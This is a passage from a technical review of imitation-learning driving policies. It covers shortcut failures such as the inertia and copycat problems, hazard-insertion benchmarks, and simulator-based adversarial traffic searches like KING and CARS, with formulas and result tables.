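Distance to the expert's path is also a poor measure of danger. A waypoint one metre to the left of the expert's adds the same amount to the loss whether the space there is empty or occupied by a lorry. Xu and colleagues criticise the usual distance error in evaluation because it compares a plan with the one path the driver took, although several others may have been reasonable. In WOD-E2E, raters instead score three possible paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments, but behaviour cloning on logs can learn only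 from the recorded path.

### Careful experts and missing near misses

Longer recordings would contain more critical seconds, but a good driver produces few of them per hour because keeping a generous gap and slowing early prevent most near misses. The rest happen when someone else drives badly, and CARLA's simple background cars cause few of those. Seyam and colleagues note that safety, cost and legal constraints prevent researchers from staging such encounters on a large scale on real roads.

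The better the expert, the fewer examples the data contain of getting out of trouble. If a policy ends up 6 m behind a much slower car with one second left to brake, its response is extrapolated from calmer scenes, because a careful expert would rarely have been in that position.

DAgger would not fill this gap by itself. It adds states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes, and in ordinary traffic those will include poor lane positions and late braking but few cars swerving at the ego vehicle. Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023) make this point about DAgger and related methods in *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*. These methods decide when the expert should take over, but usually treat the surrounding world as fixed. The paper's example is a hesitant student driver who keeps well away from other cars, so ordinary recordings would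 not show what happens when another car suddenly cuts in.

Shah and colleagues therefore choose the environments as well. The user lists a few properties of a drive, such as whether the car collided and whether it broke the speed limit. Two yes-or-no properties give four possible outcomes, and the method searches for environments that produce each one. It then favours environments where the expert and the learner are likely to have different outcomes, has the expert drive there, and adds the recordings to the training set. In CARLA tests at a four-way junction, this produced more accurate imitation than other ways of choosing environments. Accuracy here means matching the expert, including the expert's mistakes, so an accurate copy of the nervous student would crash where the student does.

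Changing the traffic while the expert drives leaves a different gap. The new data show a good response to a cut-in from the moment it begins, but not what to do after the learner has responded badly. Covering both kinds of shift would mean letting the learner drive in the altered traffic and asking the expert for labels there. If researchers can do only one, the evidence so far favours changing the traffic, because recovery data helped far less than adversarial data when Seyam and colleagues retrained two planners.

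### Experts who see more than the learner

More data of any kind cannot teach a policy to react to something absent from its input. Suppose a lorry blocks the view of a side road, and only the privileged expert knows whether a car is approaching behind it. In ten frames whose images look the same, a car is approaching in one, and the expert stops. In the other nine, the road is clear and the expert drives on at 4 m/s.

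The learner has to give one answer for all of them, and the loss determines which. The average, 3.6 m/s, minimises squared error, although the expert never chose that speed. The median, 4 m/s, minimises the L1 loss from the AIM-BEV example, so a network that minimised that loss perfectly would drive past the lorry without slowing. If something else in the image coincides with the stops, the network may learn to rely on that instead, a problem known as causal confusion.

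A sensible human driver would slow down near the lorry because there might be a car behind it. The privileged expert never demonstrates this caution, because its input always includes any hidden car. With this information, it also brakes for hidden cars before they become a threat, so near misses are even scarcer in the data.

DAgger doesn't help here either, since it queries the same expert. In Foster and colleagues' terms, the expert lies outside the set of policies the learner can represent. For the simplest form of cloning, which counts mismatches, the bound then includes the smallest mismatch any policy in that set can achieve, multiplied by both the length of the drive and the largest possible total cost. If that mismatch is 0.1%, the bound for an 80-step drive with a cost of up to 1 per step is back at 6.4, even with unlimited demonstrations.

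AIM-BEV has a milder version of this problem. Its grid shows cars even when they are behind a lorry, but it omits the speeds that the expert's braking depends on.

### From bounds to crashes

These results do not establish which scenarios will make a given policy crash. The upper bounds limit how badly a policy can do, but a policy may do far better. The lower bounds prove that bad cases exist, usually by constructing one, and Foster and colleagues describe some of their own constructions as somewhat contrived. The average error also does not determine where the mistakes fall. A policy with a total error of 0.13% might fail at every cut-in, or its errors might be scattered across empty roads where they do no harm. The training loss can be identical in both cases, and which one occurs then depends on the network's inputs, its architecture, and chance in training.

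The theory also gives little reason to blame imitation specifically for failures in unfamiliar traffic. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies equally to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards but only on a fixed set of recordings. An agent that trains by driving in a simulator where nobody cuts in has no experience of cut-ins either. It may still have an advantage over an imitator, because it hits other cars and is penalized while it is still driving badly, and a careful expert's demonstrations contain nothing comparable.

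## Shortcuts exposed by changing one thing in the input

A policy can reach a low training loss despite causal confusion, because a misleading cue predicts the expert's actions in the recordings as well as the real reason does. Researchers can expose the confusion by changing only one part of the input and comparing the policy's actions before and after the change.

### When more information makes driving worse

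*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same drives. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. The second network has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

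In the recordings, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. A driving policy instead needs $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, the probability that the expert would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, which is no higher than the expert's usual probability of braking. Recordings alone cannot in general distinguish the two, so the remedies involve running experiments or asking the expert.

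De Haan's group tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. For driving, the group cites an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks of the same design. The one that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, so that difference is less certain than it looks.

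The proposed remedy trains one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then tries out subsets in the environment or asks the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions. It found the right inputs within tens of episodes on two small control tasks, but was not tested on realistic driving.

An adversary in traffic can't alter the dashboard, but it can create situations in which either the cue or the real reason for braking is present without the other. The situations it needs to create depend on the cue.

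### The stopped car that stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a privileged expert's drives in CARLA. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Their NoCrash benchmark runs 25 routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic, and an episode fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. In the training town, their best policy completed 97% of episodes with no traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90% and 24%.

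Some of the failed cars had stopped moving. In the demonstrations, a car standing at a red light is almost always still standing in the next frame, so low speed strongly predicts no throttle. Codevilla's group call the result the inertia problem, in which the car stops for a good reason and the policy then keeps it stopped because it is stationary. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. More recordings of the same kind of driving strengthened the misleading correlation, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. Most of the best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations, not 100.

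To weaken this shortcut, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) went further in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* by splitting the policy into two stages. The first decides whether to stop or go, and learns from simulator labels that give the reason for stopping (a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle). The second produces the controls. Inertia failures on empty roads fell from 17% of episodes with a single-stage version to 1% with the two-stage version in training conditions, and from 40% to 8% in new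 weather.

They also inspected 50 episodes in which the car still got stuck at traffic lights. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the training images that most resembled what the network was attending to contained a red light. Those cars may have been waiting because the network misread the light. A stuck car therefore does not prove causal confusion, and TransFuser's creep rule would hide either fault.

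An adversary could exploit inertia by stopping in front of the ego vehicle and then driving away, leaving it stranded in a junction where other traffic might hit it. A policy can also get stuck in ordinary traffic. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows one in CARLA that stops for a pedestrian and never restarts. The subsequent crash is an inference, since these benchmarks recorded stuck cars as time-outs. A test that counts only collisions could score a stuck car as safe, as happened with openpilot's stalls on HUGSIM.

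### Repeating the last action

A policy can have a similar problem when the car is moving. If it receives several past frames, it can infer the driver's previous action from them, and because driving is mostly smooth, repeating that action is nearly always right. In the 100 hours of CARLA driving that Codevilla's group recorded, the squared change from one action to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of steps. A policy that has learned to copy its previous action has low error in training and validation, but brakes late, or not at all, when a pedestrian steps out. Chuang and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

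Dropping the past frames doesn't solve the problem, because a single image doesn't show how anything is moving. In dense traffic on the NoCrash benchmark, a policy given one frame averaged 13.1 successful episodes over 25 routes in four kinds of weather, while a policy given a history of frames averaged 34.1.

To measure copying, Chuang's group took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going. They replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The current image was unchanged and, by their account, showed no reason to stop. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases.

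Their remedy sends the past frames through a separate branch that learns to predict only how the expert's action changes from one step to the next. This prediction requires little information about the previous action, so the branch's features carry less of it. The driving branch combines those features with the current image. The share of switches fell to 16.18%, and successes in dense traffic rose to 52.0. DAgger, with 150,000 extra expert labels, reached 42.7 successes. An older method that gives more weight to frames where the expert's action changes unexpectedly had a 22.96% share of switches and 41.9 successes.

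The frozen history changes slightly more than one thing, because it also makes every other road user appear to have been standing still. Chuang's group also withheld the car's speed from all the policies, so the frames were their main source of information about motion. A policy given the speed might copy less from the images and rely more on the speed reading.

A lead car that drives steadily for a while and then brakes hard would exploit copying. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary policy drives through a junction and fails to stop behind a vehicle, so benchmark traffic already exposes the weakness. An adversary could provoke this failure reliably by timing its braking, although this is an inference.

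### Speed as a substitute for the cameras

The camera-based planners tested on nuScenes can take a simpler shortcut. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command, with no camera input. Its planned paths averaged 0.35 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD when those planners also received such readings. Predicted collision rates were almost equal, at 0.33% to 0.37%. The camera-free network did worse only on a new measure of how often the path crossed the edge of the road.

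A planner can do well on nuScenes with little use of its cameras because 73.9% of the dataset is driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. Researchers tested how VAD used its cameras by blanking all the images. Object detection collapsed, but the plan barely changed. When they altered the speed reading instead, the plan changed a lot, and a reading of 100 m/s produced absurd paths.

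The blank-image result is more damaging, because a plan that stays the same without any images can't depend much on the car in front. A planner should respond to speed, since a faster car will be further along the road in three seconds, and 100 m/s is far outside anything in the training data. The test doesn't show whether the cause is imitation, the undemanding recordings or the decision to feed speed directly into the planner. But Li and colleagues found that VAD's average error rose to 1.25 m when they removed the readings, so much of its accuracy had depended on the shortcut.

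A stopped car ahead, or a slow one cutting in, can make the current speed a poor guide to the next few seconds, even though traffic can't falsify the speedometer. Li's group worked in open loop and did not stage such encounters, so their effect on VAD remains an inference. A 2026 experiment tested the stopped-car case directly on a different model.

### Steering for the next target point

Policies tested in CARLA often receive the route as a series of target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with commands such as "turn right". The target-point version completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the command version. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the target-point version planned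 a path towards the nearest target point, which led it back to the lane centre.

This shortcut helps the car recover from the accumulating errors that theory predicts for cloned policies. It stops helping when the next point lies beyond a bend, because a path straight to it cuts the corner. Jaeger's group found cases where TransFuser and TCP drove into the opposing lane this way.

The expert never cuts corners, so imitation alone doesn't explain the error. TransFuser averages a grid of features into a single vector before planning, which discards much of the information about where the road is. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder that keeps the features' positions, collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera reduced them to 0.10. These changes to the architecture and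 training data left the method of learning from the expert the same.

An adversary could exploit the shortcut by making the ego vehicle swerve just before a turn, when the next target point is around the corner. This is also an inference, because Jaeger's group displaced the car themselves. AIM-BEV would cut less of the corner when its goal point is close, and that point can be much closer than 30 m.

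### One hazard added, nothing else changed

Most of these tests alter the policy's information about itself, while *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) alters the road. It studies Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action driver that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Such a model may hit an obstacle for one of three reasons: its internal features contain no trace of the obstacle, it cannot produce a braking path, or it has the information and can brake but the obstacle has too little effect on its plan.

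One test used pairs of CARLA scenes that matched in site, rendering and the car's own motion, but only one scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead in the lane. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples at the six sites the paper calls "seen", and in 65.0% at six other sites with different roads and scenery.

Cercola and colleagues tested the model in closed loop by placing a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in AlpaSim reconstructions of real drives and letting the model replan repeatedly. Over 24 paired reconstructions, adding the vehicle raised the share of runs with a front collision from about one in four to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). Of the 18 scenes that the model drove cleanly without the vehicle, 13 ended in a collision when it was added. Stopping would have required braking at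 no more than 1.4 m/s², slightly less than the gentle braking in the cut-in example.

A vehicle pasted into a reconstruction might look unrealistic, so the researchers ran a second test with a lead vehicle that was already in the scene. The vehicle either followed its recorded path or stopped at a point along it. The model hit the vehicle in 16 of 38 scenes when it stopped, and in none when it drove on. In the 24 scenes where avoiding the stopped vehicle required braking, the model hit it in 13, having slowed by only about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the vehicle drove on.

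The second test is close to an adversarial traffic test because only the other driver's behaviour differs between the two runs. It shows that a lead car can expose this weakness by stopping. The researchers fixed the stops beforehand rather than searching for the worst moment, so 13 in 24 is not the success rate of an optimised attack.

A simple linear classifier reading only the model's visual features could tell scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one almost perfectly (an area under the curve of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the planned path still hit it. Most plans at 8 m braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The model's written reasoning had even less influence on the plan. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways at 8 m raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned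 distance changed by 0.41 m.

The paper acknowledges that a classifier's success shows the information is present but doesn't show that the planner uses it. To find out what the planner uses, the researchers removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. They also report that on 273 real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to an obstacle (0.009). This is weaker evidence because most of those obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, which didn't call for braking.

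Cercola's group last tested whether the model could produce a braking path at all. Like DiffusionDrive, Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path from noise in steps. At each step, the group nudged the path to keep it from passing a safe stopping point, without changing the model's weights. When this guidance used the obstacle's exact position, contact fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the seen sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In the 24 lead-car scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none, so all 24 were solvable by the usual criterion.

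The contacts in the remaining 14.5% all came from obstacles 8 m away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% was therefore unavoidable, and the rest was a failure to brake in time.

The nudging helps diagnose the problem more than it fixes it, because the researchers supplied the obstacle's position and kept the intervention on throughout. A version that estimated the position from the model's own features reduced contact at the new CARLA sites to 11.7%. That version did not transfer to AlpaSim's images, and even after refitting it had trouble distinguishing stopped cars from moving ones.

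The paper does not describe how Alpamayo-1.5 was trained, so these results don't show that imitation caused its behavior. The comparison with other models doesn't identify a cause either. Senna, which chooses driving decisions in words, decided to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the hazard was present. Removing the speed input is evidently not enough to prevent collisions, since VaVAM receives no explicit speed reading but collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same closed-loop scenes. VaVAM also left the road in most runs.

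Missing data is a plausible contributor. Cercola's group found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed. They did not test this explanation by retraining the model with more such examples.

### Hazards edited into real scenes

Tests with simulated obstacles don't show whether the same thing happens with real camera images. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert hazards into nuScenes scenes, changing the surroundings as little as possible. Their benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes covering 21 tasks, from a pedestrian emerging from behind a vehicle to a collapsed road surface. Each planner received the same command, history and settings for both versions of a scene.

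Because the recorded path may run straight through the new hazard, Luo and colleagues mark a hazard region on the ground and report the unsafe rate, the share of planned paths that enter it. Their main score also takes clearance into account:

$$\text{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right),$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if path $i$ enters the region and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is its smallest distance from the region, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance. Dividing the score by the share of paths that stayed out gives the fraction of the required clearance that those paths kept on average, shown in the last column.

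| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score (HCC) | Clearance kept by paths that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 91% |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 62% |

Luo's group describe three failure patterns, based on individual examples. In the first, the planner keeps almost the same path as in the original scene and drives into the hazard, as a policy relying on speed or past motion would. In the second, it changes the path, but in the wrong direction or by too little. Impromptu VLA's paths moved the most, by 2.20 m on average, and still entered the hazard region in almost four out of five scenes. In the third, the path avoids the hazard but passes too close to it. The last column shows that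 this was common for AutoVLA and OmniDrive and rare for ST-P3. The paper does not include counts for each pattern.

The unsafe rates are harder to interpret than Cercola's contact rates. The main results omit how many paths from the unedited scenes would have crossed the same regions, so they can't show how much the planners improved once the hazard appeared. They also include no stopping-distance check, so some hazards may have been too close to avoid. A planner can also score well without responding to the hazard. When Cercola's group repeatedly fed VaVAM the same frame, its contact rate dropped to zero because its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle.

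People who checked 168 of the approved images accepted 97%, although the method does not separately check that a hazard lines up geometrically across several cameras. For adversarial traffic, the open-loop testing is probably a bigger limitation than the image edits. A blocked lane or a pedestrian stepping out would exploit the first pattern, but the benchmark shows only whether a plan enters such a hazard, not whether the car would crash.

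The results give little support for blaming imitation in particular. The seven planners differ in design, and the comparison doesn't control for how they were trained. AutoVLA was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and its unsafe rate of 81.93% is in the middle of the group.

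## Attacks optimised against a single policy

Cercola's group tested Alpamayo-1.5 with a lead car whose stopping point they had chosen beforehand. An optimised attack instead uses a search to choose how the other cars move. The search simulates the victim policy many times and changes the other cars' motion after each run, until the ego vehicle crashes or the computing time runs out. It usually finds more crashes than a set of fixed tests, but these crashes are harder to interpret because a car steering for a collision can hit even a good driver.

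KING dates from 2022, and newer methods attack newer policies. It is still worth studying in detail because it reports how its search works, how the victim policy was trained, and which crashes its own expert could have avoided.

### How KING finds a crash

The search starts from uneventful traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues choose a route for the ego vehicle through a junction in one of four CARLA towns, and give one, two or four other cars routes that pass nearby. At first the privileged expert drives these other cars, so they keep to their lanes and avoid each other. Each run lasts up to 80 steps of 0.25 seconds, or 20 seconds in total.

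The search then adjusts each adversarial car's steering and acceleration at every step, which gives 160 variables for one adversary and 640 for four. A kinematic bicycle model turns these controls into motion. The victim drives in closed loop, so it can brake or steer away.

After each run, KING calculates a cost, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}} .$$

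The term $\phi_{\text{ego}}$ draws an adversary towards the ego vehicle. If $d_t^{\,0i}$ is the gap between the outlines of the ego vehicle and adversary $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps, then

$$\phi_{\text{ego}} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d_t^{\,0i} .$$

Only the adversary with the smallest average gap counts, which discourages several cars from converging on the ego vehicle at once. The term $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ keeps the adversaries apart. It is the smallest gap between any two of them, capped at 1.25 m and negated, so it has no effect on cars further apart than that. The term $\phi_{\text{road}}$ rises steeply when a corner of an adversary comes within about half a metre of the road's edge. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms.

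The average gap is only a proxy for a collision. An adversary that stays 5 m from the ego vehicle throughout scores better than one that is 20 m away for most of the run and then hits it. KING therefore checks for collisions separately, and counts a crash as a success only if every adversary has stayed on the road and avoided hitting the others. With four adversaries, it succeeded on 78.75% of routes, compared with 60% without the two penalty terms, presumably because in more runs an adversary left the road or hit another.

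The cost function has no term for traffic rules, and the researchers show adversaries that drift into the opposing lane or change lanes for no apparent reason. They imposed few limits to let the search reach rare situations, and they warn that a penalty for leaving the lane might reduce the number of useful crashes.

### Leaving the victim out of the gradient

To reduce the cost, KING needs to know how each control changes the later gaps. Let $D_t$ be the gap between the ego vehicle and an adversary at step $t$, and let $a_k$ be one of the adversary's controls at an earlier step $k$. Writing $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ and $x_t^{\text{ego}}$ for the states of the two cars,

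$$\frac{dD_t}{da_k} = \frac{\partial D_t}{\partial x_t^{\text{adv}}}\,\frac{dx_t^{\text{adv}}}{da_k} + \frac{\partial D_t}{\partial x_t^{\text{ego}}}\,\frac{dx_t^{\text{ego}}}{da_k} .$$

Calculating the adversary's term in this sum requires only the bicycle model. KING drops the ego vehicle's term, which describes how the ego vehicle would react and would require working backwards through the observation, the network and the controllers at every step in between.

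Suppose an adversary is driving straight towards the ego vehicle and the search adds 1 m/s² of acceleration for one step. The adversary is then 0.25 m/s faster, and five seconds later it is about 1.25 m further forward. KING's gradient predicts that the gap will shrink by 1.25 m. If the ego vehicle brakes in response and ends up 0.5 m further back, the gap shrinks by only 0.75 m. The prediction overestimates the change but gets its direction right, and the next simulation shows how the ego vehicle actually responded.

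The shortcut also saves time. Hanselmann and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds per iteration without the victim's part and 3.3 seconds with it, so a 180-second budget allows about 95 iterations instead of 55. When they compared the two versions by number of iterations instead of time, the results were similar.

The shortcut would fail if the victim backed away by more than the adversary advanced, because the gradient would then have the wrong sign. Its success against AIM-BEV may therefore be a sign that AIM-BEV reacts weakly to approaching cars, although the researchers didn't measure this.

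### Results against AIM-BEV

The main experiment uses 80 routes, 20 from each town. Each method searches every route with one, two and four adversaries, which makes 240 searches per method. Each search had 180 seconds on one graphics processor. The researchers compared KING with black-box methods, which use no gradients from the simulation. Random search tries random changes to the controls. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, moves its guesses towards those that have scored best so far.

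| Search method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.7% |
| CMA-ES (best black-box method) | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| KING with the victim's gradients | 78.75% | 72.5% | 76.25% | 75.8% |
| KING | 86.25% | 82.5% | 78.75% | 82.5% |

KING made AIM-BEV crash in 198 of the 240 searches, CMA-ES in 164 and random search in 160. The "20% higher success rate" in the abstract is relative to CMA-ES's rate, and the absolute difference is 14 percentage points.

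Random search needed about 10 seconds of computing, enough for roughly seven simulated drives, to find crashes on half of the routes. An even simpler attack moved one car by up to a metre and turned it by up to 15 degrees, one second before it would have come closest to the ego vehicle. With four other cars in the scene, this caused crashes on 42.5% of the routes.

The researchers also ran both victims on a fixed benchmark of 82 short routes through junctions in Town10, a CARLA town absent from AIM-BEV's training data. They placed a vehicle at every available position and added a hand-written scenario in which several vehicles enter the junction together. AIM-BEV and TransFuser each collided on 17.5% of the routes, and the privileged expert collided on 3.7%. AIM-BEV collided this often even though its training data included difficult traffic from hand-written CARLA scenarios.

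The 17.5% and the 82.5% measure different things, even apart from the change of town. On the fixed benchmark, the policy drives each route once per evaluation. The searched rate is the share of routes on which at least one of many drives ended in a crash. Random search could simulate each route about 130 times within its budget. If every drive had an independent 1% chance of a crash, the search would find one on $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%, of the routes. AIM-BEV clearly crashed more readily than that, since half of the routes needed only about seven drives to produce a crash. A searched collision rate depends on how long the search runs, and is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic.

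### Six kinds of collision

Hanselmann and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar cases, to sort the crashes from runs with four adversaries into six clusters. They left out crashes that their expert couldn't avoid. The supplement illustrates what AIM-BEV did in each cluster.

| Cluster | Type of collision | Example with AIM-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cut-ins, and rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle | Runs into a slow vehicle during a turn |
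| b | Head-on | Takes a turn too wide and hits a car slightly off the centre of its lane |
| c | Merging | Mishandles a merge or lane change in a roundabout |
| d | Side collision with oncoming traffic | Doesn't yield to a car that turns aggressively |
| e | Ego vehicle hits another car's side | Doesn't brake when traffic in a junction fails to yield |
| f | Another car hits the ego vehicle's side | Drives on through a junction when it isn't safe |

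Cut-ins, rear-end collisions and head-on collisions were the most common crash types, but the crashes were spread fairly evenly over the six clusters. In clusters d, e and f, the usual mistake was a failure to brake or yield. TransFuser made many of the same mistakes. In one example, an adversary stops inside a junction, and TransFuser doesn't slow down enough to avoid it.

Because the two victim policies fail in similar ways, Hanselmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary CARLA traffic contains too few situations of this kind. Cluster b fits that explanation well. CARLA's background cars stay close to the centre of their lanes, so a policy that turns too wide rarely collides with them unless an adversary shifts a car sideways.

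Other clusters of failures have plausible causes that more data would not remove. AIM-BEV's grid covers the road ahead and to the sides but not behind, and the researchers partly attribute the merging failures to this limited view. Both attacked policies also plan from a single frame, which may not show whether a car approaching a junction is about to stop or drive through.

### When a crash counts against the victim

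The headline rate of 82.5% includes crashes that nobody could have avoided. To identify them, the researchers replayed the adversaries' motion with the privileged expert driving the ego vehicle. With four adversaries, the expert avoided 76.25% of the crashes. KING found crashes on 78.75% of those routes, so about 60% of the routes had a crash that was avoidable by this standard. Most of the gap between 60% and 82.5% comes from crashes the expert did not avoid, which occurred on just under 20% of the routes. The researchers give no such figures for random search or CMA-ES, so it is unclear whether KING's advantage would be as large if only avoidable crashes counted.

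The expert's forecasts rely on privileged information that neither victim had. Its success therefore shows that a safe path existed, but not whether AIM-BEV could have found it from its grid.

Because the adversaries replay fixed trajectories, the expert may also avoid a crash through lucky timing, as a retrained policy can. AIM-BEV avoided 43% of the held-out crashes after further training on ordinary data alone. Nor does the expert's failure prove that a crash was unavoidable, because the expert responds to danger by braking and will fail in some scenarios that a driver could have survived by swerving.

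A crash in a solvable scenario can still be another car's fault. KING's objective depends on the gap between the cars, so an adversary that accelerates into the ego vehicle's rear bumper scores as well as one that cuts in. Most of the crashes in a test can therefore be ones in which another car hits the ego vehicle. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a collision as the ego vehicle's fault only if its front edge makes contact while it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. They used an earlier generator, SceneControl, to place another car within 10 m of a rule-based ego vehicle, and gave the surrounding traffic an aggressive driving policy. The ego vehicle collided in 28.15% of scenes but was at fault in only 0.84%.

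The front-edge rule is easy to apply but crude. Under this rule, the ego vehicle would not be at fault in KING's cluster f, where it drives into a junction when it should have waited, and another car hits its side.

### CARS and the careful driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, take their standard from regulation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, compares an automated system with a "careful and competent" human driver. Their method, CARS, records the adversary's trajectory $\mathcal{T}$ in a run that ended in a crash. It then replays $\mathcal{T}$ with a model of such a driver in place of the victim. If $K = 1$ means that a run ends in a collision and $K = 0$ that it doesn't, the crash counts against the victim when

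$$K(\text{victim}, \mathcal{T}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad K(\text{reference driver}, \mathcal{T}) = 0 .$$

The main reference driver reacts after 0.75 s, then brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² or at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency, taking a moment to reach full braking. It follows the victim's original path and can't steer away from it. It brakes only for a vehicle that is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards it. If a car comes from behind, the reference driver doesn't brake, so the replay ends in the same collision and the crash doesn't count.

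In the cut-in from the worked example, the gap is 12 m and closes at 6 m/s. After 0.75 s, 7.5 m remain, and avoiding contact requires braking at 36/15 = 2.4 m/s². This is well within the comfortable range, so a crash would count against the victim. Below a gap of about 9 m, the reference driver would hit the car even with full braking. At 8 m, however, a system that reacted at once would need to brake at only 36/16 = 2.25 m/s². A standard based on human reaction times can therefore classify as unavoidable some crashes that a machine could easily have avoided.

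On nuScenes scenes, CARS produced 408 collisions with its main victim, a diffusion planner, and 88.7% of them counted against that planner. The share was at least 86% with two other planners. Xiao and colleagues applied the same test to three other crash-generation methods: STRIVE, the diffusion-based generator SafeSim, and Bezier-CAT, a simple rule that steers a car to intercept the ego vehicle.

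| Method | Share of crashes that count against the victim | Number that count | Time steps in which the adversary exceeds physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 362 | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13 | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 121 | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 30 | 36.39% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes would also have happened to the reference driver, so its raw collision count is very weak evidence about the victim. The SafeSim figure is less certain, because its 13 crashes are 44.8% of a total of only about 29. KING was not part of the comparison, and its 76.25% comes from a different expert, victim and set of scenes.

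Responsibility is only indirectly part of the search, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as part of it. A classifier picks the vehicle best placed to threaten the ego vehicle and updates that choice during the run. A diffusion model trained on traffic data generates the vehicle's motion, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for approaching the ego vehicle, closing in from the side and making contact. None of the rewards involves the reference driver, which the researchers use only to check the finished crashes.

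The share is probably high because the adversaries drive gently. Their peak acceleration averages 2.26 m/s², compared with 6.12 m/s² for STRIVE. When the researchers gave the adversary a simpler motion model but kept the same rewards, it drove less smoothly and the share fell to 45.2%.

The reference driver can't steer, so 88.7% is a lower limit on the share of crashes that some driver could have avoided with the adversary's motion fixed. Xiao and colleagues also checked every crash with two other reference models, one from Japanese guidance and one that defines safe distances mathematically. Under all three models, the victim was responsible for 73.8% of crashes and nobody could have avoided 2.2%. The verdict on the remaining 24% depended on the model. At a German roundabout, where braking along a fixed path is less effective, the share of crashes that the main model classed as avoidable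 dropped to 57.5%.

### Two victims with similar teachers

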